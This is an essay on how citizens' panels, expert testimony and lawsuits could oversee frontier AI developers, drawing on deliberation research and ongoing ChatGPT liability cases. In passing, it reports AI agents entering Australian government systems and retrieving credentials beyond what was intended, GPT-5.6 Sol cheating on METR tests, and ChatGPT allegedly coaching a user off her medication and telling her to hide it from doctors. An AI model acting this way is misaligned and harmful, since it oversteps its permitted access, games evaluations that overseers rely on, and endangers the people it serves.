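When two experts disagree about a model, a panel that can't settle the technical question has to decide which expert to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could reasonably make this choice. He distinguishes esoteric statements, which only specialists can check, from exoteric ones, which other people can check too. A novice who can't check an expert's esoteric statements may still find evidence about the expert. Goldman lists five kinds of such evidence, which the table below applies to frontier AI.

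| Evidence | What a panel could ask | Why it may mislead in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Does each expert answer the other's objections? | A good debater can sound convincing without being right |
| Agreement | Do other experts reach the same view? | They may rely on the same tests and company data |
| Credentials | Who vouches for the expert's competence? | The field is young and has few settled standards |
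| Interests | Who pays the expert or controls their access? | Many of the best-informed people work for developers |
| Track record | Were the expert's earlier predictions correct? | The worst harms are rare, and models change quickly |

An expert who answers every objection while her opponent leaves several unanswered seems to know more about the subject. Goldman treats this as a useful but delicate sign, because a quick and polished reply may come from practice at debating. Developers can afford communications staff to prepare their witnesses, while a university researcher might not have such staff.

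**Agreement.** Ten experts who agree are not necessarily more convincing than one. What matters is whether the others would have noticed if the first had been wrong. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let X mean that one expert calls a model safe, and Y that a second expert does. The strength of the evidence from both is:

[P(X | safe) ÷ P(X | unsafe)] × [P(Y | X, safe) ÷ P(Y | X, unsafe)]

Suppose the first expert would call 90% of safe models safe, but also 30% of unsafe ones. She is three times as likely to approve a safe model as an unsafe one, so if she approves a model, a panel that began with even odds should now think there is a 75% chance that it is safe. Approval from a second expert who is equally reliable and works independently would raise this to 90%. But if he repeats whatever she says, his approval adds no evidence and the figure stays at 75%, however many colleagues do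 the same.

A second expert who is only partly independent of the first still adds some evidence by agreeing, if he studied the first one's reasoning and would sometimes have rejected it. A panel on frontier AI should ask whether the experts ran their own tests or interpreted the same figures from the developer. METR has teams at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so similar conclusions about the two companies might partly reflect one organisation's methods.

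Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement among experts, because established experts award it to people who have mastered the methods they consider fundamental. Credentials are less reliable evidence of expertise when a field hasn't agreed on its methods, and OpenAI has said that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments. A senior job at a frontier developer is good evidence that someone understands current models, but it also gives them a reason to defend the company.

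Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may exist because companies chose more promising drugs to study, but a panel would still want to know who had paid for the reports.

Refusing payment doesn't remove every conflict of interest. An evaluator may need the developer's permission to continue its work, and a nonprofit may depend on donors who are worried about AI. A bias that the whole field shares is harder to find. Goldman notes that researchers may exaggerate their evidence to attract funding. A company's staff and its critics could both have reasons to overstate how powerful AI is, and a third expert from the same field might share those reasons.

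Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence available to a novice, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts could assess when it was made. Most people can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether an astronomer was right.

This works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would barely help a panel decide between them, because the chance of such a decade is about 90% on the first estimate and 99% on the second. Panels would learn more from smaller claims that they can check. For example, nobody needed technical training to see that OpenAI changed its account of whether its agent had retrieved credentials in the Medicare breach.

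Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that these are the right things to look for but doubts that novices who don't know whom to trust can use them to find out. A well-prepared spokesperson can seem more convincing than a real expert who debates poorly. Judging whether experts are too dependent on one another takes detailed knowledge of their field, because scientists constantly rely on work they haven't checked. A critic can therefore dismiss almost any consensus as groupthink, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether the charge is fair. Levy concludes that people mostly use such evidence to extend their existing trust to new sources, so it helps only those who already trust the right people.

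This objection seems strongest for arguments and agreement. A panel can read a contract to find out who paid an expert, though it would still have to guess how much the money affected the findings. If Levy is right, the organisers who choose a panel's experts strongly influence its conclusions. The panel could reduce that influence if it had a budget to hire an adviser and the right to call its own witnesses.

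### Whether a diverse group can do better

The variety of a panel's members might make up for their lack of expertise. Landemore (2013), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, argues that including more people can improve a deliberative assembly's decisions, and uses this to argue for choosing representatives by lot. The variety that matters is cognitive diversity, or differences in how people see a problem and look for solutions.

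Her argument draws on a mathematical result, the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem. Under certain conditions, a group of varied problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individual ones, because the best may all think alike and get stuck in the same place. For example, if answers to a problem are scored out of 100, two engineers with the same training might both get stuck on an answer worth 80. A nurse working alone would stop at 60 and a teacher at 70, but the nurse can see how to improve the teacher's answer to 90, so together they do better than the engineers.

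The example works only if the nurse and the teacher can tell that 70 is better than 60, and 90 better than 70. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, criticises Landemore's use of the theorem for relying on an "oracle assumption", roughly that the group will recognise a better answer once somebody proposes it. He thinks this assumption underestimates how complex political problems are.

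Members of a lay panel can often judge one another's ideas about everyday uses of AI. Once a teacher has explained how pupils get around a chatbot's restrictions, the rest of the panel can see the problem and may think of a remedy. But a member who suggests a new way to stop a model from deceiving its developer cannot show the others that it would work. A diverse panel would probably think of more possible harms and safeguards than a uniform one, though not be much better at testing them.

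Benson concludes that diversity can't by itself show that democratic deliberation makes better decisions than every undemocratic alternative, though he doesn't deny that diversity is useful. The argument from legitimacy could still hold if he is right, because people may have a claim to a say in which risks others impose on them even if a committee of experts would estimate those risks more accurately.

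### What people have learned about technical subjects

*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews research on deliberative forums and reports that participants gain factual knowledge and change their views in response to evidence. But how much they learn, and about what, also matters. Participants in Meta's forum on AI glasses got much better at recognising definitions, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use barely rose. People who have learned what an AI agent is may still be unable to judge whether an agent was tested well.

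The reform of kidney allocation in the United States shows how the public can contribute to a technical decision. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the system of the early 2000s took account of how long patients had waited and how many extra years a transplant was likely to give them. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people, gave too little weight to medical urgency or treated some demographic groups worse than others. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula included ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

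This was an open consultation that included patients, advocates and experts, so it is weak evidence about panels chosen by lot, but it does suggest how to divide the work between lay people and specialists. Patients would have had to rely on specialists to predict how long someone would live after a transplant. They needed much less help to discuss whether younger people should come first because they would probably gain more years. Doctors could also check their predictions against earlier patients' outcomes, whereas an AI developer has few earlier cases from which to predict the harm a new kind of model might do.

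Professional overseers rely on experts too. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes the US Supreme Court's deliberations in *Chevron*, which involved technical arguments about emissions. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo argues that courts have increasingly responded to technical complexity by checking procedure, such as whether an agency kept a proper record and gave reasons. They seldom ask whether it reached the right answer.

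A citizens' panel could ask whether a developer ran the tests it had promised and replied to its critics. This would catch carelessness and some broken promises, but a developer can follow every step of a good procedure and still be wrong about its model.

### Sorting the questions in a release decision

Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It could release the model to everyone, offer it only to security firms for three months, or keep it inside the company. The decision involves questions of fact, questions of value and some that mix the two.

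| Question | Kind | What a panel can do |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model find flaws that attackers could use? | Fact | Ask who ran the tests and whether anyone has repeated them |
| How likely is its release to cause an attack that closes a hospital's emergency department? | Fact, with little evidence | Ask for a range of estimates, and describe what a closure would mean for patients |
| Should hospitals accept some extra risk so that everyone's software gets repaired faster? | Value | Judge |
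| Should small clinics get the model before paying customers? | Value | Judge |
| Has the developer tested the model enough? | Mixed | Say how much doubt is acceptable, once experts have explained what more testing would reveal |
| Is the model safe enough to release? | Mixed | Set a limit for experts to compare with their estimates |

A model is safe enough to release if the chance *p* that the release will cause a serious harm is lower than the highest chance *t* that people would accept in return for the benefits. Experts are better placed to estimate *p*, but they have no special authority over *t*. Whether a model is safe enough is therefore not a purely technical question, although developers often present it as one.

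In a simple cost-benefit calculation, *t* is the value of the benefit divided by the cost of the harm. If the harm is 1,000 times as large as the benefit, a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 would be justified. But people may reasonably want a stricter limit if software companies get most of the benefit while hospital patients bear most of the risk. Affected people can also contribute facts. A nurse may know how long a ward can manage on paper records, which would help experts estimate how much damage an attack would do.

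Suppose a panel sets the highest acceptable risk from a model at 1 in 1,000 a year. If all the experts put the risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the model passes, and if they all put it above 1 in 100, it fails. The decision is harder when their estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and nobody can narrow the range. Somebody then has to decide whether the developer must show that the risk is low or its critics must show that it is high. A panel can make this value judgment even when nobody can verify the estimates. Putting the burden on the developer will delay some harmless models, while putting it on the critics will probably let some dangerous ones through. A panel should hear about both consequences before it chooses.

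It would also help to set *t* before anyone has seen the estimates for a particular model. Otherwise a developer that had already found a risk of 1 in 500 could argue that 1 in 400 was the natural limit.

Facts and values do not separate perfectly, because experts make value judgements when they choose what to measure. A developer that tests whether its model can attack power stations but not small clinics has made a choice about whose safety deserves attention. METR faced a similar choice when it decided how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Leaving all technical matters to experts, as a crude reading of Buhmann and Fieseler might suggest, would hide these choices. A panel could ask to see the list of planned tests before testing begins, and the results under each reasonable counting method.

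### Months of work and a seven-week lead

The reports on Meta's forums about chatbots and AI glasses came out roughly six and seven months after the events. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' scores on many tests into its Capabilities Index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, models that led the index held the lead for a median of seven weeks. At that pace, the leading model would change about four times between a forum and its report.

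This comparison makes deliberation look slower than it needs to be. A model that loses the lead usually remains in use, and the new leader may come from another company. The participants had also given their verdicts by the end of each event, so the organisers could have published the main results within days. Still, if a panel started work only when a model was ready for release, organisers would have very little time to recruit and brief it.

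Other public decisions take much longer. Caputo notes that changing one number in the US standard for fine-particle air pollution took three years and involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. The reform of kidney transplants took 20 years. There are also limits to how much organisers could speed up a discussion. Enríquez and colleagues argue that people need time to understand one another's views and revise their own, and that hurrying them would sacrifice much of the value of deliberation.

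Panels are therefore better suited to setting standards than to approving individual models. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on serious harm could apply to later models too. But standards can become outdated. People who set rules for a chatbot that answers questions might want different ones for an agent that works unsupervised for days. A developer could agree in advance to reconvene the panel after such a change.

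### AI agents that deliberate for people

AI agents might speed up public input by taking part in discussions on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested this idea with 746 American adults recruited online. Each participant used three processes, in random order, to divide a budget among four priorities in an area of AI safety. For privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and people's ownership of their data.

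| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant talked with four AI agents playing the parts of other people | 7.6 |
| Representation by an agent | An AI agent interviewed the participant, then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without a discussion | 6.1 |

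According to the study, representation by an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% appears to come from a separate questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. On the table's ten-point scale, agents closed only 0.8 points of the 1.5-point satisfaction gap, or about 53%. The difference in perceived fairness between agents and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

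None of the 746 participants deliberated with another human, so the study can't show how agents compare with an ordinary citizens' panel. Asked which they would prefer, participants were evenly split. They changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had represented them, which suggests that people reconsider a little less when an agent argues for them. The study also measured what participants thought of the process, not whether it led to better budgets, so they could have been satisfied with a budget that rested on false claims.

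In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions between agents that represented simulated people. An agent had more influence over the final budget if its instructions told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents also gained influence by stating their preferences in numbers or by speaking later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on any of the other four models. Telling an agent to be more analytical did not significantly change its influence.

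These results are worrying for a process that is supposed to reward good arguments. Someone who knew about them could instruct their agent to be long-winded and stubborn. Even if nobody meant to cheat, people who naturally give more assertive instructions might gain an unfair advantage. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they haven't tested whether this would balance the agents' influence.

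Agents may also agree too easily. In 1,000 earlier simulated discussions about how to govern groups of AI agents, all ended as early as the rules allowed because the agents had already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets partly to force the agents to make trade-offs.

### Whether AI help removes the need for trust

Some AI tools could make a lay panel much less dependent on its experts. Caputo expects AI to translate technical documents into plain language, point out the assumptions behind a conclusion and let people ask questions about very large records. A panel could ask an assistant to find every place where a 300-page system card contradicts an earlier one, then read those passages itself. But an assistant can't recover evidence that a developer has redacted.

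Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss private information that a company can't share with ordinary people, but they didn't test this. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a developer's incident logs and then argue for its user's priorities in light of them. The user couldn't check whether the agent had understood the logs, or whether the developer had given it all of them. They would have to trust the agent, just as they would otherwise have to trust an expert who had seen the evidence.

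The agents in the study were also not independent of one another, because those that represented people and the one that wrote the budgets all ran on the same Google model. If that model underestimated a risk, every agent could make the same mistake, so their agreement would add little evidence beyond one agent's view. Using the model to deliberate about Google's own products would also create an obvious conflict of interest.

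Tessler and colleagues, who also work mainly at Google DeepMind, describe a different role for AI, mediating between people who still state their own views. In an earlier experiment, a system called the Habermas Machine drafted statements of common ground for groups of up to five people, who tended to endorse them more than statements written by human mediators. But the researchers acknowledge that when an AI summarizes 1,000 opinions, it is hard to check whether it invented some of them. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, combining the tables' statements in groups of ten, then combining the ten results. Participants could inspect the statements at each stage.

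This method helps with opinions, because the people at each table know what they said, but not with technical facts that nobody at the table knows. Tessler and colleagues discuss using AI as an "expert on tap" to supply those facts. They warn that the AI would need to be nearly as reliable as a human expert and might lead people towards a predetermined conclusion.

A panel could at least choose its AI assistant with some of the care it should take in choosing experts. Organisers could pick a model from a company with no stake in the decision, plant errors in a set of documents, and count how many the model finds. A good score would be a reason to rely on the assistant to spot contradictions in a system card. It would be a much weaker reason to believe the assistant's forecast of how a new model will behave in untested situations, because the organisers would have no correct answers to check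 the forecast against.

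## Complaints, appeals and lawsuits by affected people

A citizens' panel can set a limit on the risk a model may pose, but the panel will usually have disbanded by the time someone thinks the developer has exceeded that limit. That person needs a way to challenge the developer, and so does anyone whose interests the panel overlooked. The main ways to do so are complaints, appeals and lawsuits.

### The case for contestation

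Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people need ways to complain, appeal and sue even when companies consult them. Votes and surveys show what most people prefer, but a majority may not notice a harm that falls mainly on a minority. In deliberation, the company usually chooses the questions, and a consensus in the room can hide the objections of people who weren't there. Cohen and Suzor also think "the public interest" has no settled meaning, so people should be able to reopen old decisions as new uses of AI appear. A company also has more reason to listen if someone might successfully challenge it.

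One proposal sets out three requirements for holding AI companies to account. People must be able to organise, because few individuals have the time, money or technical knowledge to take on an AI company alone. Several bodies must share power and check one another. People also need information from sources other than the company.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows why formally dividing power may not be enough. The company's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving clear and specific reasons, then backed down when staff and investors objected. Cohen and Suzor comment that a body with the power to remove another has little formal incentive to explain itself. They prefer many partly independent bodies, such as auditors and safety officers with a legal duty to report wrongdoing and protection from arbitrary dismissal.

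Sharing information can also help people organise. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, use the website Turkopticon to warn each other about bad requests. Turkopticon's organisers also campaign for better conditions. Cohen and Suzor suggest similar public databases of incidents involving generative AI.

Cohen and Suzor's argument is mostly conceptual, and they accept that researchers still need to find out which forms of contestation work. Adding routes for contestation could also favour groups that are already well organised. Cohen and Suzor want objective criteria for entry to a forum instead of invitations from the company, but they would not open every forum to everyone.

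### Individual appeals and collective challenges

People use an individual appeal to try to correct one decision, and a collective challenge to try to change the rule or system behind many decisions. Suppose a chatbot's abuse filter wrongly suspends Swahili speakers twice as often as English speakers. Each successful appeal restores one account but leaves the filter unchanged. Someone would have to compare many cases to find the pattern, then persuade the company or a court to address it.

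Cohen and Suzor find that most existing procedures handle individual complaints. Class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, face several obstacles. The group needs a recognised legal claim and proof that the company caused the harm. Some courts also require a concrete injury, which makes it hard to use a lawsuit to prevent future harm. Others require a separate assessment of each person's loss. Lawyers may not take the case if the likely damages are low.

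Easier access to court would help only where the law limits what a company may do, so Cohen and Suzor also want affected groups to have a formal role in negotiating the rules.

### Four questions from North Carolina

In November 2026, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, proposed four questions for testing any law or policy on AI:

- Who is affected?
- What harm does the policy keep track of?
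- Where can people complain?
- Who has the power to put the harm right?

A policy that answers only the first two questions helps the government see what is happening but leaves out the other two, which concern what an affected person can do about it. The title refers to the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between formal rules and institutions (*niti*) and what they deliver to people (*nyaya*).

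Gaikwad and colleagues read 49 documents on AI governance from 19 US states, 31 of them from North Carolina. They also interviewed nine members of that state's AI Leadership Council, five before it released an AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards.

An agency's duty to affected people doesn't always give them a right they can enforce. North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework says that a state agency using AI "shall provide notice to those who may be impacted by its use", but also that the framework creates no enforceable right. An official who gives no notice may have to answer to a superior, but the person who should have received it can't enforce the duty.

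The table shows how five of the state's documents answer the last two questions.

| Document | Status in September 2026 | Where can a person complain? | Who can correct the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Use Framework | In effect inside government | Nowhere specified | The agency, but no individual can compel it |
| AI roadmap | Advisory | A proposed feedback channel that staff would read | Nobody with a binding duty |
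| Senate Bill 735, on AI safety incidents | Proposed | No individual procedure | The attorney general |
| House Bill 934, on deepfakes | Proposed | Civil court | Courts |
| Session Law 2024-37, on AI-made sexual images | In effect | Police or civil court | Prosecutors and courts, which can order an image's destruction |

For the state's own AI systems, Gaikwad and colleagues found "visibility-first governance". Duties to list and monitor the systems were in effect, but AI-specific ways to challenge or correct a decision were still advisory. One reason is that a complaints office needs staff and legal standards. One council member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates". Another reason is that a governor can order agencies to make an inventory, but the legislature has to create a right to sue.

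Gaikwad and colleagues also noticed that remedies were most specific where an individual could be held legally responsible, such as someone who makes a sexual deepfake, and weakest where the state itself was responsible. An inventory might make protection less likely if legislators take it as evidence that they have already dealt with AI. Gaikwad and colleagues call this "legitimacy before protection" and present it as a risk that still needs testing.

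The evidence is strongest for North Carolina, because each of the other 18 states contributed only one report. The researchers interviewed no residents affected by the systems. Ordinary law also gives people some recourse. If the state refuses someone benefits, she can already appeal to a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts, though she has little reason to question the AI's role if she doesn't know it had one.

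The study covers governments that use AI, so applying its findings to the companies that develop AI is an inference. Governments owe people fair procedures that private companies often don't. Still, the laws on frontier developers have the same gap. California and New York require developers to report incidents to the state but give affected people no right to see the reports.

### Rights in the EU and Colorado

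Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a national market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. They don't have to show that the breach harmed them. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the complainant has no right to a particular result.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, if the decision relied on a high-risk AI system such as one that screens job applicants. The employer or other organisation that used the system, rather than the company that trained the underlying model, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant might therefore learn that the software ranked her low but not why, because the employer may not know.

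These rights are weaker for general-purpose models, because the Commission's AI Office supervises their developers rather than national authorities. Article 89 lets companies that build products on such a model complain formally to the AI Office. People who use those products have no equivalent right, although they can still write to the office. A harmful conversation with a chatbot would also rarely count as a decision about the user under Article 86. Gaikwad and colleagues add that the EU has delayed its obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, which leaves fewer breaches to complain about before then.

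Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, weeks before enforcement was due to begin. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, the new law gives consumers notice, correction and human review when automated systems help make important decisions about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so a tenant who asks for a human review and gets no reply can't sue the landlord under this law. She is still better protected than if she had to rely on an agency to follow its own policy.

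### Three affected people

Most people harmed by a frontier developer would have to rely on older laws. The table below applies the four questions to a chatbot user, a patient whose medical records a developer's agent has opened, and a neighbour of a planned data centre. The last two rows add what each person would have to prove and could expect to get.

| | Chatbot user | Patient | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
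| Who is affected? | The user, relatives, and anyone the user harms | Everyone whose records the agent could reach | People who share the site's water supply or power grid |
| What harm is tracked? | The developer stores conversations, but may not connect them with an injury | The developer and the hospital may each have logs | Planning documents may estimate water and power use |
| Where can they complain? | A court or an attorney general | The hospital, a privacy regulator or a court | A public hearing, then a court |
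| Who can correct it? | The developer or a judge | The hospital, the regulator or a judge | The council or a judge |
| What must they prove? | A defect or carelessness that caused the injury | Poor security, or a serious invasion of privacy | Little at a hearing, but a legal error in court |
| What is the likely remedy? | Money, and possibly new safeguards | Better security, an apology or compensation | A refusal, conditions or a negotiated benefit |

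### A user harmed by a chatbot

Users and their families have mostly sued for negligence (a lack of reasonable care) and under strict product liability, which can make a company pay for a defective product even if it was careful. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, rely on strict product liability among other theories. They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

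They also have to prove that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, which OpenAI denies. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's reply that, if anything could be called the cause, it was wholly or partly his "misuse" of the product.

On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own claim, but one judge can manage the evidence and legal arguments the cases share. Of the eight cases in the original motion, five concern deaths, including those of two minors (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

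All eight cases allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable testing or warnings, and that its memory, humanlike manner and tendency to agree with users encouraged psychological dependence. These shared claims about design give the families more to investigate together than a few bad replies would. But the order also paused the cases and barred motions to force disclosure until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's father opposed it. A family that sued early may lose time waiting for the others.

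Another lawsuit cites OpenAI's own rules as evidence against it. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February 2026. In their complaint, her parents note that the Model Spec made the ban on reproducing copyrighted text a firm limit but gave its guidance on medical advice less authority. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* quotes the complaint as saying, "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed".

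The case shows how published model rules can help an injured person, who can compare what a company chose to prohibit with what it did not. Companies might respond by publishing vaguer rules. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. Discontinuing the model may protect other users, but it doesn't settle whether the company owes her parents compensation.

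People outside the United States have sued too. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, brought their case in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT steered him towards harmful ideas about death and alerted nobody when he asked about ending his life, 23 days before he died. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they want damages and restrictions on children's access until someone has independently verified that ChatGPT is safe. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) adds that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, helped bring the suit. Few families abroad could manage a case in California without such help.

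People can be affected by an AI system without using it. Survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and relatives of the victims, have sued OpenAI over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that a chatbot is not a product and that the company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the federal court accepts the first argument, the product-liability claims could fail no matter how dangerous the design was. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

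A court can sometimes act before the most serious harm occurs. In April, a woman sued OpenAI, saying her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Within days, a San Francisco judge ruled that his account must stay blocked and ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, while her lawyer said the company had refused to do so for months, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She could identify a particular account and an immediate danger, but someone worried about the next model's hacking skills could not.

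### Someone whose records an agent opened

OpenAI reported no evidence that its agents had seen anyone's medical records when they entered Australian government systems in 2026. If an agent did open an Australian patient's records in a public hospital's database, and federal privacy law covered the hospital, the patient would normally complain to the hospital first. If its reply didn't satisfy her, she could go to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which can investigate and award compensation. She would need to show that the hospital had not taken reasonable steps to protect her information.

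That complaint is about the hospital's security, not the developer's decision to run the agent. Since June 2025, Australians have also been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy. They don't have to prove a financial loss, but they must show that the invasion was intentional or reckless. A developer could reply that it never told the agent to break in. The patient would then have to show something like that staff knew their agents might enter other people's systems and ran them anyway. The best evidence would be in the developer's messages and logs.

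A government can sue on behalf of people who don't know that an agent has affected them. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Iowa's lawsuit against OpenAI includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. A win for Iowa might make future testing safer but not compensate a patient in Australia.

### A neighbour of a planned data centre

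The neighbour of a proposed data centre has a big advantage because she can object before it is built. The project usually needs permission from a local authority, and sometimes an agreement with a utility that regulators must approve. At a public hearing, she can ask how much water the data centre will use and who will pay for new power lines, without having to prove that the project will injure her. If the authority approves it anyway, a court will usually consider only whether the authority followed the law, not whether its decision was wise.

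Residents of Tucson, Arizona, changed the design of a large data-centre campus called Project Blue but did not stop it. In 2025, the developer wanted the city to annex the site, which would have connected it to the city's water supply. Residents packed public meetings to object to the campus's water and electricity use, and that August the city council voted unanimously against annexation. The developer then pursued the project outside the city with air cooling, which needs much less water, and Arizona's utility regulator approved an electricity supply agreement for it in December. Residents who were worried about water therefore gained more than those worried about electricity.

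They had influence because the developer needed a vote from councillors whom residents could remove. A frontier AI developer usually needs no such vote to release a model.

Residents need the right figures even when they get a hearing. Gaikwad and colleagues note that, under a rule, the state may learn how much a data centre consumes while residents still have nowhere to complain. One member of the North Carolina council doubted the value of making companies disclose how many tokens (pieces of text) their models process, because the number would be "fairly meaningless" unless the energy source was also known. Another pointed out that the council had no members from communities that might oppose data centres.

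Residents can also bargain. A third member imagined a town accepting a data centre in return for 10% of its tokens for free. A community benefit agreement, which IHRB recommends, could make such a promise enforceable. But residents would need a say in what to ask for, because free AI would be poor compensation for a household that mainly wanted lower electricity bills.

### Harm without notice

People can't complain about an AI system if they don't know it affected them. A patient may never hear of a break-in, a job applicant may not know that a model ranked her, and a small business may blame an ordinary hacker for an AI agent's attack. Courts mostly act only when someone sues, so they do little about hidden harms.

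An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against an institution, could help if the law also allowed investigations without a complaint. The service is usually free, and an ombudsman may be able to obtain records that an individual can't. But most can only recommend a remedy. Australia's robodebt scheme used averaged income figures to demand money that many welfare recipients did not owe. The national ombudsman reported on it in 2017, yet the government kept using the method for more than two years afterward. Cohen and Suzor describe how the scheme's errors and illegality came to light through complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage, class actions and several official inquiries. An AI ombudsman would probably need similar outside pressure.

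### Many contributors

Several companies may contribute to one injury, and each can blame the others. For example, if an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, one company may have trained the model, another may have given it tools, and a third may have failed to fix the flaw the agent exploited.

California's Supreme Court dealt with a simpler version of this problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction, and the injured man couldn't show whose shot had hit his eye. The court shifted the burden of proof, so each hunter had to show he was not responsible. A hospital could argue for the same approach, but it would first have to show that each company had been careless.

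Illness and suicide have many causes as well, and the usual standard of proof can produce odd results. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people in some group would suffer a certain harm in a given year anyway, and a faulty chatbot raises this to 15. Among a million users there would be 150 cases, of which the chatbot caused 50. With no other evidence, the chance that it caused any particular case is:

(150 − 100) / 150 = 33%

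A civil claimant normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. All 150 could therefore lose, even though the company caused 50 of the injuries. If the chatbot had tripled the risk instead, there would be 300 cases, each with a 67% chance of having been caused by the chatbot. All 300 claimants might then win, including 100 whom the company had not harmed. In general, if a product multiplies a risk by *R*, the chance that it caused a given case is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which is above 50% only when *R* is greater than 2.

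Chat logs can improve on these averages because they record what the chatbot told a particular person. Where the logs don't help, a court could shift the burden of proof to the company or make it pay each claimant a third of their loss. Either approach would make it harder for a company to avoid liability for harms it caused, but could also make the company more cautious than users want. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and many would lose useful answers if ChatGPT refused all such questions to avoid lawsuits.

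### Small losses and future harms

A class action lets people combine claims that are too small to bring alone. If a company wrongly takes $30 worth of value from each of two million people, it gains $60 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $30. Bernard and Hendrix report that in October, lawyers for a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. The court still has to decide whether the case can proceed as a class action. Claims over deaths and psychological injuries are harder to combine this way because each person's history differs, which helps to explain why the ChatGPT families asked for coordination instead.

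State attorneys general can also combine complaints. On 14 October, eight of them filed similar suits accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, observe that the states did not wait for federal AI rules. A state that alleges deception can focus on whether the company's statements were true, so it may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. But the state decides which claims to bring and whether to settle, and the families can't make it pursue the remedy they want. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may answer many of the same questions differently.

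Complaints, appeals and lawsuits do little about a risk that hasn't yet caused any harm. A hospital that faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious AI attack next year has a good reason to object now, but a court may refuse to hear its case until an attack has happened.

### Evidence in the developer's hands

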